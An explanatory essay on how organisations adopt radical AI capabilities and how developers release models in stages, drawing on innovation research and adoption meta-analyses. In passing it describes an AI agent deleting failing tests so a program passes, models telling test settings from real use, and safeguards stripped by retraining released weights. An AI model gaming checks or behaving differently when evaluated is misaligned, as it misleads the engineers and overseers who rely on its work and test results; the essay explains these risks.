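# How organisations adopt radically new AI capabilities, and how developers release them in stages

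## What it means to adopt an AI capability and to release one in stages

Adoption is an organisation's decision to take up a technology. Staged release is a developer's practice of opening a technology to outsiders in steps, each of which expands who may use it, what it may do or how much they may use it. In artificial intelligence the two happen close together. The company that trains a model usually has its own staff use it first, then selected customers, then the public, and every customer has to decide whether to adopt the model and then learn to use it well. The term "staged release" became common in 2019, when OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, published its language model GPT-2 over nine months, releasing smaller versions first. Many leading developers have since kept their models on their own computers, so they now mostly widen access to a running service in steps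 and only sometimes publish model files.

### Models, weights, interfaces and agents

An AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models are usually built from layers of simple processing units, joined by connections of varying strength. A model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and training adjusts them when the model makes errors. The first phase, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, so the label shifts to newer models as they appear.

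*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a tiered approach to publishing weights, explains that publishing a model's weights lets other people reuse, modify and adapt the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download from the internet. It adds that downstream users can then change the model without restriction.

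A developer that keeps the weights private can still sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers and receive the answers. The policy researcher Toby Shevlane named the general idea "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises its advantages: the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor what users do and revoke their access. These controls don't work once someone else has a copy of the weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, API access, downloadable and fully open. More open release raises the risk of misuse but reduces the concentration of power in a few companies.

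Customers rarely use a bare model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The distinction matters for safeguards, the measures that prevent or limit harm. Some are trained into the model's weights, such as refusals of dangerous requests. Others are built around the model, such as input and output filters, monitoring and limits on permissions. A developer can tighten a filter overnight, but changing a trained refusal takes more training. Both kinds of safeguard are weaker against someone who has the weights. Google DeepMind's research agenda *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that an outsider can often remove a model's safeguards through further training. An outsider who runs the model privately also has no need to keep the filters.

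An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). Developers build agents by adding scaffolding, which is software that gives a model memory, tools and a loop in which to plan and act. An agent with access to the terminal can run a faulty command directly, whereas a person has to copy and run a command written by a chatbot. The permissions people grant an agent therefore matter as much as the quality of its answers.

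### Adoption and implementation, deployment and release

Adoption is the decision to use a technology, and implementation is the period afterwards in which people learn to use it well, or fail to. Klein and Knight (2005), in *Innovation Implementation*, compare adoption to buying an exercise machine and implementation to using it regularly and properly. They argue that organisations often blame an innovation for failures that lie in how they put it to use. Klein and Sorra (1996), in *The challenge of innovation implementation*, judge success by whether the intended users make "appropriate and committed use" of the technology. A signed contract for an AI service is therefore evidence that an organisation has adopted it, but little evidence that people there use it well.

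The more users have to learn, the wider this gap is likely to be. Klein and Knight cite a study of project engineers in which those who used more complicated technology were less satisfied and slower to become competent. That is one reason to treat radical technologies, which demand much knowledge an organisation does not yet have, separately from improvements to familiar tools. It is also a reason to separate them from "disruptive" technologies, which start out worse by the main customers' standards and later displace the established product.

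For developers, deployment means putting a model to practical use, inside or outside the company that built it, and release means making it available to anyone outside. A company can deploy a model internally for months without releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from development by the system's function. An internally deployed system is already performing tasks and generating value, but only for its maker. A model can also be released without being put to use. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that making components available does not make them usable, since a person who downloads a large model still needs the computing infrastructure to run it.

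Terminology varies between sources. Bengio and colleagues use "deployment" for a developer making a complete system available for use, and "model release" for giving others access to the underlying model, by download or through an API. The choice of word can have legal consequences. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally, and Kwon and Casper found that the enforcement powers in a US federal bill of September 2025 would apply only to systems that a company releases externally.

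### One model's path from training to daily use

Suppose a developer has just finished training a frontier model called Heron. At this point, a few dozen researchers can run it, and it has no connection to the internet or to the company's other systems. To withdraw it, the developer only has to stop running it. The main danger is theft of the weights, because the developer couldn't recall a stolen copy.

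Next, the developer's evaluators, and perhaps some outside specialists, test Heron in a sandbox, an environment that restricts its access to files and networks. They measure whether it can help with dangerous work such as cyberattacks, and they attack its safeguards to find the weak ones (red-teaming). Access ends when the session ends. The developer uses the results in a gate, a check that Heron must pass before it moves to the next stage. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt that such a check can establish much. Performance depends on the exact wording of a test, so testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and some models now distinguish test settings from real use. Tests can also overstate ability. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed substantial human repair before a real project could use it.

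Several thousand of the company's own staff then start to use Heron, greatly extending its reach. As an agent, it may read the company's private code, propose changes to it and launch experiments on the company's computers. Kwon and Casper observe that developers often run internal models with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request, because the users are employees and the restrictions reduce performance. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) distinguish between permissions to read, write and execute, and they found no public evidence of which ones developers grant. This stage can last for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The company can cut Heron off within minutes, but it can't as easily undo what Heron has already done, such as writing code that engineers have since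 built on.

After some months, the developer gives twenty outside firms access through an API, having vetted who they are and what they want Heron for. This arrangement is known as trusted access. Heron now has access to whatever those firms connect to it, and the developer may not be able to see what that is. The developer can still withdraw Heron easily. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of this kind because the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption. Auditors may also get access at this stage. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes staged release largely as giving experts access to examine the model before the general public has it.

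After public release, anyone who opens an account can use Heron, perhaps with limits on volume or tools. The developer can still perform a rollback, withdrawing the new version and restoring the previous one, but thousands of businesses may have built products on Heron by then and would have to adapt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes another risk at this stage, in which outsiders discover a technique that sharply improves a model already in service and many users gain a capability that never went through safety testing. If the developer also publishes the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* recommends publishing weights only after a closed period has passed and the developer is confident that little systemic risk remains.

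The organisation adopting the capability takes the last step. Suppose an insurance company adopts Heron to help 400 claims handlers. Its managers decide which handlers may use it and whether it can only read claim files or also approve payments. Both the developer and the insurer can then withdraw access. Doing so becomes more expensive for the insurer over time, because once it has reassigned staff and redesigned its procedures around Heron, it would have to rebuild its old way of working.

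### Misuse, misaligned action and ordinary error

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts harms by who, if anyone, intends them, because different causes need different remedies. The simplest category is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm against the developer's wishes. For example, a fraudster might have Heron write thousands of convincing letters to the insurer's customers. Vetting users, filtering requests and monitoring accounts can all help address misuse.

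A model's action is misaligned if its developer or user did not intend or authorise it. For example, an engineer asks Heron to make a program pass its tests, and Heron deletes the tests that fail. Tighter permissions and a reviewer who reads the changes might have prevented this, but vetting the engineer would not have. Google DeepMind defines misalignment more narrowly, to cover harm that the system causes "knowingly". In this technical sense, the reason for the harmful output must lie in the system or its training, where an examiner could in principle find it, and not in some outside circumstance about which the system had no information.

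Ordinary errors can happen even when the user means well and the model is aligned. In an example from Google DeepMind, medical staff pass on important facts by word of mouth, so a system that sees only the digital records lacks those facts and may recommend the wrong treatment. Similarly, a handler at the insurer who has spoken to a claimant may know something that was never added to the file. The organisation adds to the problem when its staff stop checking the system's output. Bengio and colleagues describe users who accept incorrect output because it reads fluently and confidently.

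Real incidents can mix these causes, and the research agenda does not present its groups as exclusive, but the three harms grow at different points along Heron's path. The opportunity for misuse rises with the number of outsiders who have access. The damage from a misaligned action depends on how much the model can affect, which may be greatest inside the developer, before any release. Ordinary error increases with reliance, so much of it will appear late, in customers' offices. A release schedule that controls only the number of users therefore deals mainly with misuse.

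### The price of a cautious start

Releasing an AI capability in stages lets people learn from small failures. A fault that surfaces among twenty firms does less damage than the same fault among millions of users. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this method "observe and mitigate". Developers deploy at increasing scope, watch each stage through monitoring, incident reports and rewards for people who find flaws, and then add safeguards against the problems that occur.

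But the features that make an early stage safe also make it a poor source of information. Twenty vetted firms with good engineers include few fraudsters and probably check their results more carefully than the public would. Rare faults may also not appear at all. If Heron makes a certain dangerous error once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 2,000 tasks will most likely miss it, while a million tasks would produce about ten cases. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its own document that one of the best ways to identify a model's new capabilities is to deploy it and see what people do with it, but that this approach is unsuitable for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, where even one case would be too many. Developers have to rule out those harms before release, using weaker evidence.

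Each stage also needs people to supervise the system, and their work changes as access widens. Inside the developer, engineers review the code Heron writes, but Stix and colleagues warn that AI systems may come to produce code faster than humans can examine it. Once the public can use Heron, no staff could read every exchange. Google DeepMind proposes a hierarchy in which automated monitors that use little compute pass suspicious cases to more capable ones, though people must still judge the hardest cases. At the insurer, the handlers who supervise Heron are new to it. Klein and Knight report that even a beneficial innovation tends to lower performance at first, while managers press for normal output, so the handlers have the least time to check Heron's work in the months when they know it least. The developer's checks may show that Heron is fit for release, but not that the insurer has anyone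 free to catch its mistakes.

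## What makes a technology radical, incremental or disruptive

How well the insurer's handlers can check Heron's work depends partly on how unfamiliar Heron is to them. Management researchers have several terms for an unfamiliar technology, which have different meanings but are often used interchangeably. "Radical" concerns how much an organisation has to learn, "competence-destroying" whether its existing skills keep their value, "architectural" whether the parts of its work still fit together in the same way, and "disruptive" which customers a new product serves first. A technology can be extreme in one of these respects and ordinary in another.

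### Knowledge, skills, links and markets

An incremental technology, unlike a radical one, improves on what an organisation already knows how to do. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) gives the example of a company that makes large ceiling fans. A better blade or a stronger motor would be incremental, because the engineers already understand blades and motors. A move to central air conditioning would be radical, because they would have to learn about compressors and refrigerants. Incremental changes can still add up to a large improvement. Between 1968 and 1973, a series of them allowed Kasper Instruments, which made machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon wafers, to shrink the smallest pattern its machines could print from fifteen microns to five.

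In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson classified major technical advances by their effect on the skills an industry already has. According to AcaWiki's summary of their study, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a competence-enhancing advance lets firms keep using their skills and routines, which tends to strengthen the leaders, while a competence-destroying advance makes those skills much less useful and gives newcomers an opening. They studied airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers, and found no competence-destroying innovations among the airlines. The Open University course *Technology, innovation and management* gives microcomputers, which challenged IBM's competences, as an example of a competence-destroying advance. Old knowledge can stay useful even when an advance requires new knowledge. For example, an airline that buys its first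 jets has to retrain its pilots and mechanics, but its knowledge of routes and schedules keeps its value.

Henderson and Clark thought that the contrast between radical and incremental missed an important group of changes. They separated knowledge of a product's components from architectural knowledge, which is knowledge of how the components work together. A modular change replaces the concept behind a component without changing the links between components, as when a digital dialling device replaces an analogue one in a telephone. An architectural change keeps the components but changes the links. A portable fan would be an architectural change for a company that makes ceiling fans. It still has a blade, a motor and a control system, but the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, so its size, its weight and the airflow affect one another in new ways.

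Architectural change is hard to notice because companies organise themselves around the product they already make. A fan company, for example, might have a motor group and a blade group that meet regularly to discuss whatever mattered in the old design. When a portable fan arrives, they may keep discussing those issues even though different ones matter in the new design. Radical change is easier to notice because it makes the need for new skills obvious.

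Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School used "disruption" to mean a process in which a smaller company starts with customers whom established firms overlook, improves its product, and then wins over the mainstream (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015, *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*). These first customers may be undemanding buyers who would accept a simpler product (a low-end foothold) or people who had gone without one (a new-market foothold). In the 1970s, for example, Xerox sold expensive photocopiers to large corporations, while school librarians made do with carbon paper. Makers of personal copiers sold to the librarians first and later took a large part of Xerox's market. A sustaining innovation, by contrast, makes a product better in the eyes of existing customers. It may be a small change, such as a fifth blade on a razor, or a major breakthrough.

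Henderson and Clark's paper also discusses Xerox but explains its difficulties differently. The small copiers required little new science, and Xerox had invented the core technology, yet they point out that it needed almost eight years of false starts to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share. They think Xerox had trouble designing the new machine, whereas Christensen thinks it had little reason to want to, because its best customers were asking for something else. Danneels (2004), in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, quotes a footnote in which Christensen and Joseph Bower observe that established firms had often led in developing competence-destroying technologies when existing customers needed them. On the first explanation, a firm has to reorganise its engineers so that it can see the new links between components, while on the second it has to find customers who want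 the new product.

### The same technology in different organisations

All four distinctions depend on the organisation as well as the technology. Central air conditioning is radical for a maker of ceiling fans but routine for a maker of air conditioners. According to Henderson and Clark, established aircraft manufacturers knew they needed expertise in jet engines but did not foresee how jets would change the way the engine interacted with the rest of the plane. But Tushman and Anderson found no destruction of competence at the airlines that flew the planes.

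Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Disruptive Innovation* that no innovation is inherently disruptive. The internet was a sustaining innovation for mail-order retailers, who could use it to earn more from their existing business model, but it was disruptive to shops that could not use it to lower their costs. Whether an innovation is disruptive also depends largely on where a firm chooses to sell it. In the 1950s RCA put transistors into products for its existing market, while Sony put them into cheap radios for teenagers.

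Most of this research concerns manufacturers whose products face new competition, and an insurer that buys an AI service is in a different position. Henderson and Clark suggest that their idea may also apply wherever an organisation's tasks form linked parts of a stable whole, and they mention marketing and finance. For an adopter, then, the components are tasks and the links are handovers between people. Disruption applies less easily because it concerns which firms win a market, and an organisation can adopt a technology that disrupts other firms or none at all.

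### Three AI cases

The table classifies three uses of AI, each for one particular user. A different user would change several of the entries.

| Technology and user | New knowledge needed | Existing skills | Tasks and links | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion, for an experienced programmer | Little: incremental | Enhanced | Both largely unchanged | Sustaining |
| Chat assistant, for a law firm with established clients | Moderate | Enhanced for partners, partly devalued for junior lawyers | Tasks recognisable, links changed: architectural | Sustaining |
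| Agents that fix software defects, for an established software company | Much: radical | Review and design gain value, routine coding loses it | Both changed | Sustaining |

Code completion, which proposes the next few lines while a programmer types, is an incremental change for an experienced programmer. It mainly requires her to read code and tell whether it is right, which she can already do. She still designs the program, tests it and sends it to the same reviewers. The change is bigger for the company that makes her editing software. Older editors listed possible completions by fixed rules, whereas a language model predicts them from examples, so the company needs expertise in machine learning. But the suggestions appear in the same place and she accepts them in the same way, so the change is close to modular for that company. Code completion is not incremental for an office worker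 who has never programmed, because he can't judge what it proposes. If it still lets people like him make small programs that they used to do without, it has a new-market foothold.

The law firm's chat assistant is the easiest of the three to misjudge. It changes the links between research, drafting and review, but each remains a recognisable task, and the assistant looks like a better search engine because a lawyer can start typing questions within minutes. When a junior lawyer wrote the first draft, the partner who corrected it could see how well the junior had understood the case. The partner learns much less about that from a fluent machine-written draft. Someone also has to verify the citations, and the junior loses some of the practice through which lawyers learn to review. A managing partner who treats the assistant as an incremental purchase will probably buy licences, offer an hour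 of training and leave the links between tasks unchanged.

How a law firm charges also affects how well the assistant suits it. A firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when a task takes less time, while a firm that charges fixed fees keeps the saving. The internet similarly suited catalogue retailers better than shops. Christensen and colleagues cite research finding that pharmaceutical companies were slow to pursue technologies that did not fit the way they made money. The assistant is mainly a sustaining technology for both law firms, because they would still be serving their existing clients. It would be disruptive if a company used it to sell machine-written contracts to small businesses that could never afford a lawyer, and the contracts were mediocre at first but improved until the law firms' own clients switched.

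Agents that carry out whole tasks require the most learning. Suppose an agent receives a report of a software defect, finds the fault, changes the code, runs the tests and submits the result. The software company has to learn how to specify a task precisely enough to delegate it, which permissions to grant, how to review more changes than its engineers used to write, and how to trace a wrong action back through dozens of steps. The links between roles change too, because a support worker who reports a defect may now set off the repair directly, without a team leader deciding who should do it and whether it is worth doing. A company with thorough automated tests and well-documented code has less to learn, but for most companies these agents are a radical technology.

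AI agents can be radical without being disruptive, as long as the company uses them to improve a product for its existing customers. Established firms often introduce radical innovations of this kind. Danneels cites a study of office products and consumer durables by Chandy and Tellis, which found that established firms introduced about 75 per cent of the radical innovations after the Second World War. The finding is weaker evidence against Christensen than it looks, because Chandy and Tellis counted a product as radical only if it gave customers substantially better benefits. Their sample therefore favours sustaining innovations over products that start out worse.

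### Labels applied after the outcome

A manager deciding whether to buy a technology needs to classify it in advance, and critics of Christensen's theory doubt that anyone can. Danneels observes that all of Christensen's case studies concern technologies that succeeded, although many others with disruptive potential failed, such as the Iridium satellite telephone system. Someone who studies only successes can find a pattern in them even if some were lucky. Danneels also asks when a technology becomes disruptive. Digital photography might have become disruptive when photographers changed cameras, or only when the photo-processing laboratories closed, in which case the laboratories could not have used the label as a warning.

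The iPhone shows that whether a product counts as disruptive depends on what it is compared with. Christensen predicted that it would not succeed, but by 2015 he and his colleagues were describing it as a sustaining innovation among smartphones that later disrupted the laptop. That account may well be right, but analysts can fit the theory to almost any result if they can choose the comparison after seeing the sales.

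Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh put the theory to a broader test in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had themselves cited as examples of disruption. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation* reports, they interviewed and surveyed 79 industry experts about these cases. The questions covered four conditions:

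- The leading firms were already improving their products along a path of sustaining innovation.
- The improvements had outrun what customers could absorb.
- The leading firms had the ability to respond to the newcomer.
- They floundered as a result of the innovation, which the interviewers explained could mean losing significant market share.

Only seven of the 77 cases, or 9 per cent, met all four conditions. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) reports that 53 cases met the first condition, that leaders were on a path of sustaining innovation, and only 17 met the second, that improvements outran customers' needs. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later first-hand account of the study, adds that in almost 40 per cent of cases the established firms could not have responded, as with postal services facing email. In almost 40 per cent, no disruptive entrant displaced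 the established firms.

King and Baatartogtokh counted a condition as met whenever the experts on a case disagreed about it, so strict scoring does not explain the low total. The evidence is thin, however. With 79 experts for 77 cases, many verdicts must rest on one person's judgement, sometimes about events as remote as nineteenth-century beef processing. The condition that most cases failed is also open to dispute. The experts were asked whether improvement had exceeded what "most customers" could absorb, but a low-end foothold requires only that some customers have more than they need, and a new-market foothold depends on people who were not customers at all. Personal copiers could succeed even if no corporation found its Xerox machine too good. The figure of seven therefore probably understates how many cases fit the later version of the theory, although the cases in which the established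 firms had no means of responding or kept their position would still not fit.

Christensen, Raynor and McDonald published their article about three months after the study. They do not mention the study, but they defend the theory in general terms. They say that critics sometimes attack shortcomings that later refinements have dealt with. They add that success was never part of the definition, so a disruptive entrant that fails does not refute the theory, and that full displacement can take decades. These replies protect the definition but make it less useful for forecasting. If neither a failed entrant nor a surviving incumbent counts against the theory, a manager who hears that a product is disruptive learns little about what will happen.

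In their 2018 review, Christensen and colleagues cite the study only in passing, as part of a debate about where the theory applies, but they answer the criticism that the theory works only in hindsight by testing its predictions. Forecasts published in 2004 agreed with later events in four of six industries. Researchers who did not know the outcomes also classified 48 new ventures at the chipmaker Intel, and using the theory produced a statistically significant improvement in their predictions of which would survive. Business students also predicted survival better after a short lesson in the theory. Christensen and colleagues concede that the student experiment was small and that survival is a crude substitute for market leadership. The students had also judged six ventures before the lesson, so practice may account for some of their improvement. These results are better evidence than explanations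 made in hindsight, but they come from a handful of industries and one company's ventures.

In MIT Sloan Management Review, King and Baatartogtokh recommend that managers use the best parts of disruption theory alongside older methods of strategic analysis and treat its case studies as warnings of what may happen. For an organisation deciding whether to adopt an AI system, the useful warning is to watch for a cheap service that its customers currently find inadequate.

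### What an organisation can judge beforehand

The other three distinctions depend less on hindsight, because an organisation can examine its own knowledge and work before it signs a contract. The fan company, for example, can find out today whether any of its engineers understand refrigerants.

Knowledge is the easiest to assess. Danneels describes a method proposed by Helfat and Lieberman, in which a firm compares the resources it has with those a new field requires and lists the gaps. They had in mind firms entering a new line of business, but the method works for adopters too. The insurer might find that its handlers know how to assess a claim, but that nobody knows how to test an AI system on old claims or has worked out which payments a machine should be allowed to approve. It can then train people, hire them or bring in a partner. If the list of gaps is long, Heron is radical for this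 insurer, even if it is not radical for a competitor.

A handler's tasks are to read the file, check the policy, estimate the loss, approve the payment and write to the customer. If Heron only summarises files, it changes how handlers read them and adds the task of checking the summary. If it also approves payments, handlers no longer take a last look at the claim before it is paid. The second use is far more radical, even though the model is the same.

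The links between teams are the hardest to judge because much of the information they share isn't written into any procedure. Handlers may mention a suspicious repair garage when they pass a file to the fraud team, and automatic approval would end those conversations even if no one intended that. Henderson and Clark describe a 1970s carmaker whose engineers used their usual methods to design a bonnet in a new, thinner steel. In testing, the bonnet vibrated with the engine. The methods had always worked with the old steel, but no one knew quite why. A trial can expose a broken link like this as long as it includes the teams on both sides of the handover.

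Experience with the old system can also get in the way. When Canon brought out a machine that held the pattern a small, exact distance above the wafer instead of pressing the two together, Kasper's engineers inspected it and dismissed it as a copy of their own. They used the same criteria as for their older machines, which meant they gave no weight to the redesigned mechanism that controlled the gap. Kasper had sold a machine with a similar feature since 1973, and when customers complained about its accuracy, the company blamed much of the problem on their processing errors. It left the industry in 1981. The insurer could make the same mistake by judging Heron only on how quickly it closes a file. Speed was a sensible measure when every file passed through a handler who might notice something wrong.

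## Which organisational factors predict adoption

Listing what an organisation would have to learn can help it judge how radical a technology is for it, but not how likely it is to adopt the technology. For decades, researchers have compared adopters with non-adopters by size, number of specialists and centralisation, meaning how closely top managers control decisions. Two studies from the 1980s that separated radical technologies from incremental ones both suggest that technical specialists are important. Their findings on size and centralisation conflict, and later research has not resolved either conflict.

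### Food processors and shoe manufacturers

*Organization Strategy and Structural Differences for Radical Versus Incremental Innovation* (Ettlie, Bridges and O'Keefe, 1984) tested whether radical technologies need a different kind of organisation. In the food-processing industry, firms with an aggressive technology policy and a concentration of technical specialists were more likely to adopt radical processes and packaging. Incremental process changes were more common in large, complex, decentralised firms with market-focused growth strategies. Radical adoption also appeared to require centralised decision-making, so Ettlie and colleagues inferred that radical change needs more support from top managers.

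They also linked radical adoption to having more generalists, which seems to contradict the finding about specialists. Both findings could be true of a firm that keeps its specialists in one strong engineering group and gives most other staff broad jobs. Fewer departments would then have to agree before the firm installed an unfamiliar production line.

Dewar and Dutton (1986), in *The Adoption of Radical and Incremental Innovations*, studied 40 footwear manufacturers and classified new production technologies as radical or incremental by how much new knowledge they contained. Depth of knowledge, measured by the number of technical specialists, was important for adopting both kinds. Larger firms were likely to have more specialists and to adopt radical technologies. Dewar and Dutton found no association between either kind of adoption and decentralised decision-making, managers' attitudes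 to change or exposure to outside information. They concluded that managers who want new production technology should invest in specialists and can worry less about those other factors, which researchers had found important in fields such as social services.

Large size was associated with radical adoption in the footwear study but with incremental change in the food-processing study. A large firm has more money and specialists, which should help it adopt radical technology, but it also has more departments that can object. The balance may differ between industries. It is also hard to tell whether size itself matters in footwear, because the large firms were usually the ones with specialists, and a large shoe company with few engineers might be no more likely to adopt radical technology than a small one.

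Popular beliefs about firm size are a poor guide to adoption because they mostly concern invention. Chandy and Tellis, in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, describe a common perception that large, established firms rarely introduce radical products. Even if that were true, the same firms might readily buy radical machinery or software from others. For example, an insurer that would never develop its own language model can still be one of the first to use one.

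### Correlations from larger collections of studies

A single industry can be unusual, so researchers also combine many studies in a meta-analysis. Fariborz Damanpour's influential 1991 meta-analysis pooled about two dozen studies of organisational factors and innovation. Later researchers have drawn different lessons from it. *Does Innovation Mediate Firm Performance?*, by Vincent, Bharadwaj and Challagalla, emphasises that the relationships stayed fairly stable across studies and settings. *Innovation across types of organization*, by León Mendoza (2015), emphasises that they varied with the type of innovation, the stage of adoption and the type of organisation.

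In *Organizational Complexity and Innovation* (1996), Damanpour used three decades of published studies to test whether 14 conditions change the effects of size and structural complexity on innovation. The link between size and innovation depended on how researchers had measured size, how uncertain the organisations' environment was, whether they provided services, and whether they sought profit. It also depended on whether the innovations were technical and whether they were products. Neither of his two final models includes radicalness as a condition, so they do not support the idea that size matters more for radical technologies.

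Vincent and colleagues combined 134 samples from 83 studies published between 1980 and 2003. After weighting the studies by size and correcting for unreliable measurement, they found that innovation had an average correlation of 0.23 with specialisation, 0.16 with organisational size, 0.16 with managers' openness to change and 0.15 with available resources. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Managers' length of service had practically no relationship with innovation, and centralisation had no significant one. Among organisational capabilities, past innovation had the highest correlation, at 0.49, but this figure comes from only four samples.

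These correlations are too weak to predict much about an individual firm. If specialisation and innovation both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.23 means that a firm in the more specialised half has about a 57 per cent chance of being in the more innovative half, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. For a firm in the larger half, the chance is about 55 per cent.

León Mendoza found a higher average correlation for specialisation, 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.46), across studies covering 1,693 firms. That would raise the 57 per cent to about 63 per cent. Her selection of studies may explain part of the difference. She considered only technical innovations and excluded studies of a single innovation, while 30 of the samples in the other meta-analysis recorded only whether a firm had adopted something. Vincent and colleagues found that such yes-or-no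 measures lower the correlations. León Mendoza also found that specialisation mattered more in manufacturing than in services, so results from shoe factories may not apply as well to an insurer.

These syntheses also measure specialisation somewhat differently from Dewar and Dutton. León Mendoza counts the different occupations or job titles in an organisation, whereas Dewar and Dutton counted technical specialists. An insurer that employs actuaries, lawyers, doctors and loss adjusters would score highly on variety of occupations even if none of those employees could test an AI system.

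The studies also mix firms that adopt technologies with firms that invent them. Of the 134 samples, 86 concerned new products and only 34 concerned new processes. In a later version of their work, *Antecedents, Consequences, and the Mediating Role of Organizational Innovation*, Vincent, Bharadwaj and Challagalla (2005) argue that most earlier researchers failed to separate the two activities. They say researchers have often treated structure as important for adopting innovations, while resources and capabilities help a firm generate its own. They therefore restricted the later version to innovations that firms had developed internally. This makes it a better study of invention, but the older, mixed figures are more relevant to adopters.

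The syntheses provide little evidence about radical and incremental technologies separately. Thirty of the 134 samples dealt with radical innovations and 21 with incremental ones, but Vincent and colleagues compared products with processes instead. They did so because the same innovation can be radical for one organisation and incremental for another, so two researchers might classify it differently. Their categories are more consistent, but combining radical and incremental innovations can hide opposite effects. Suppose centralisation has a correlation of 0.2 with radical adoption, because a determined chief executive can overcome opposition, and −0.2 with incremental adoption, because staff who have no say stop suggesting improvements. The average over equal numbers of both would be zero. The insignificant overall result for centralisation is therefore compatible with what Ettlie and colleagues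 found in food processing.

More recent work on information technology puts greater weight on managers. *A Meta-analysis of IT Innovation Adoption Factors* (Mangula, van de Weerd and Brinkkemper, 2017) combined 35 studies of organisations deciding whether to adopt systems such as cloud computing. Five factors consistently affected the decision: advantage over current practice, compatibility with existing work, support from top managers, organisational readiness and competition. An organisation's size had a significant effect when firms adopted the technology to serve customers better, but not when they adopted it to make internal work more efficient. An insurer that uses Heron to speed up claims handling would be mainly in the efficiency group.

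The table combines these results. Its figures are average correlations with innovation of all kinds.

| Factor | Radical technologies | Incremental technologies | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specialists | More adoption in food processing and footwear | More adoption in footwear | Moderate; 0.23 and 0.39 for variety of occupations, a related measure |
| Firm size | More adoption in footwear | More adoption in food processing | Moderate for innovation overall (0.16), weak for any difference between the two kinds |
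| Centralised decisions | More adoption in food processing, no association in footwear | Less adoption in food processing, no association in footwear | Weak and conflicting |
| Aggressive technology policy | More adoption in food processing | Market-centred strategy more typical | Weak; one industry |
| Managers' openness to change | No association in footwear | No association in footwear | Moderate for innovation overall (0.16), weak for either kind alone |
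| Outside information | No association in footwear | No association in footwear | Weak for either kind; 0.16 for network ties overall |
| Support from top managers | Apparently needed in food processing | No separate result | Moderate for IT adoption overall |
| Available resources | No separate result | No separate result | Moderate for innovation overall (0.15) |

### What a sample of 40 firms can detect

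Dewar and Dutton's three null results deserve much less weight than their finding about specialists, because a sample of 40 firms will usually miss a modest correlation. Researchers normally call a correlation statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. With 40 firms, a correlation must be at least about 0.31 to be significant. Sample correlations vary around the true value, so if that value were 0.31, about half of studies this size would miss it. For 80 per cent of them to detect it, the true correlation would have to be about 0.43.

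If the true correlation between managers' openness to change and adoption is 0.16, the average in the large meta-analysis, a study of 40 firms would find a significant result only about one time in six. Researchers would need roughly 300 firms to find one 80 per cent of the time. Dewar and Dutton would therefore probably have found no significant effect even if managers' attitudes matter this much. Their result rules out a strong effect, but it is weak support for advising managers to leave attitudes alone. These figures are for a simple correlation, and a statistical model that separates several overlapping factors usually needs even more firms.

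Small samples also make it hard to show that a factor matters more for one kind of technology than another. Suppose that, among the same 40 firms, size has a correlation of 0.35 with radical adoption and 0.25 with incremental adoption. Only the first is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that size is irrelevant to incremental adoption. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.10 in a sample this small, so researchers would have to test the gap itself. The same caution applies to the IT studies, where size was significant for one group of innovations and not for the other.

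Surveys of an industry leave out firms that have gone out of business, which can make a factor seem to predict adoption when it doesn't, even in a large sample. Suppose ten of 20 small firms and ten of 20 large firms buy a risky new machine, and the cost bankrupts five of the small buyers. A researcher who surveys the industry later finds the machine in five of 15 small firms and ten of 20 large ones. Large firms seem more willing to adopt, although they were only better able to survive a bad purchase.

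Another problem arises when the same manager supplies all the answers. A manager who is proud of a new system may remember top management as supportive and the organisation as ready, even if they were not. Because of this risk, Damanpour controlled in 1996 for whether studies drew their data from similar sources. Mangula and colleagues also counted studies that measured only an intention to adopt, and a manager's enthusiasm could easily influence both that intention and the other ratings.

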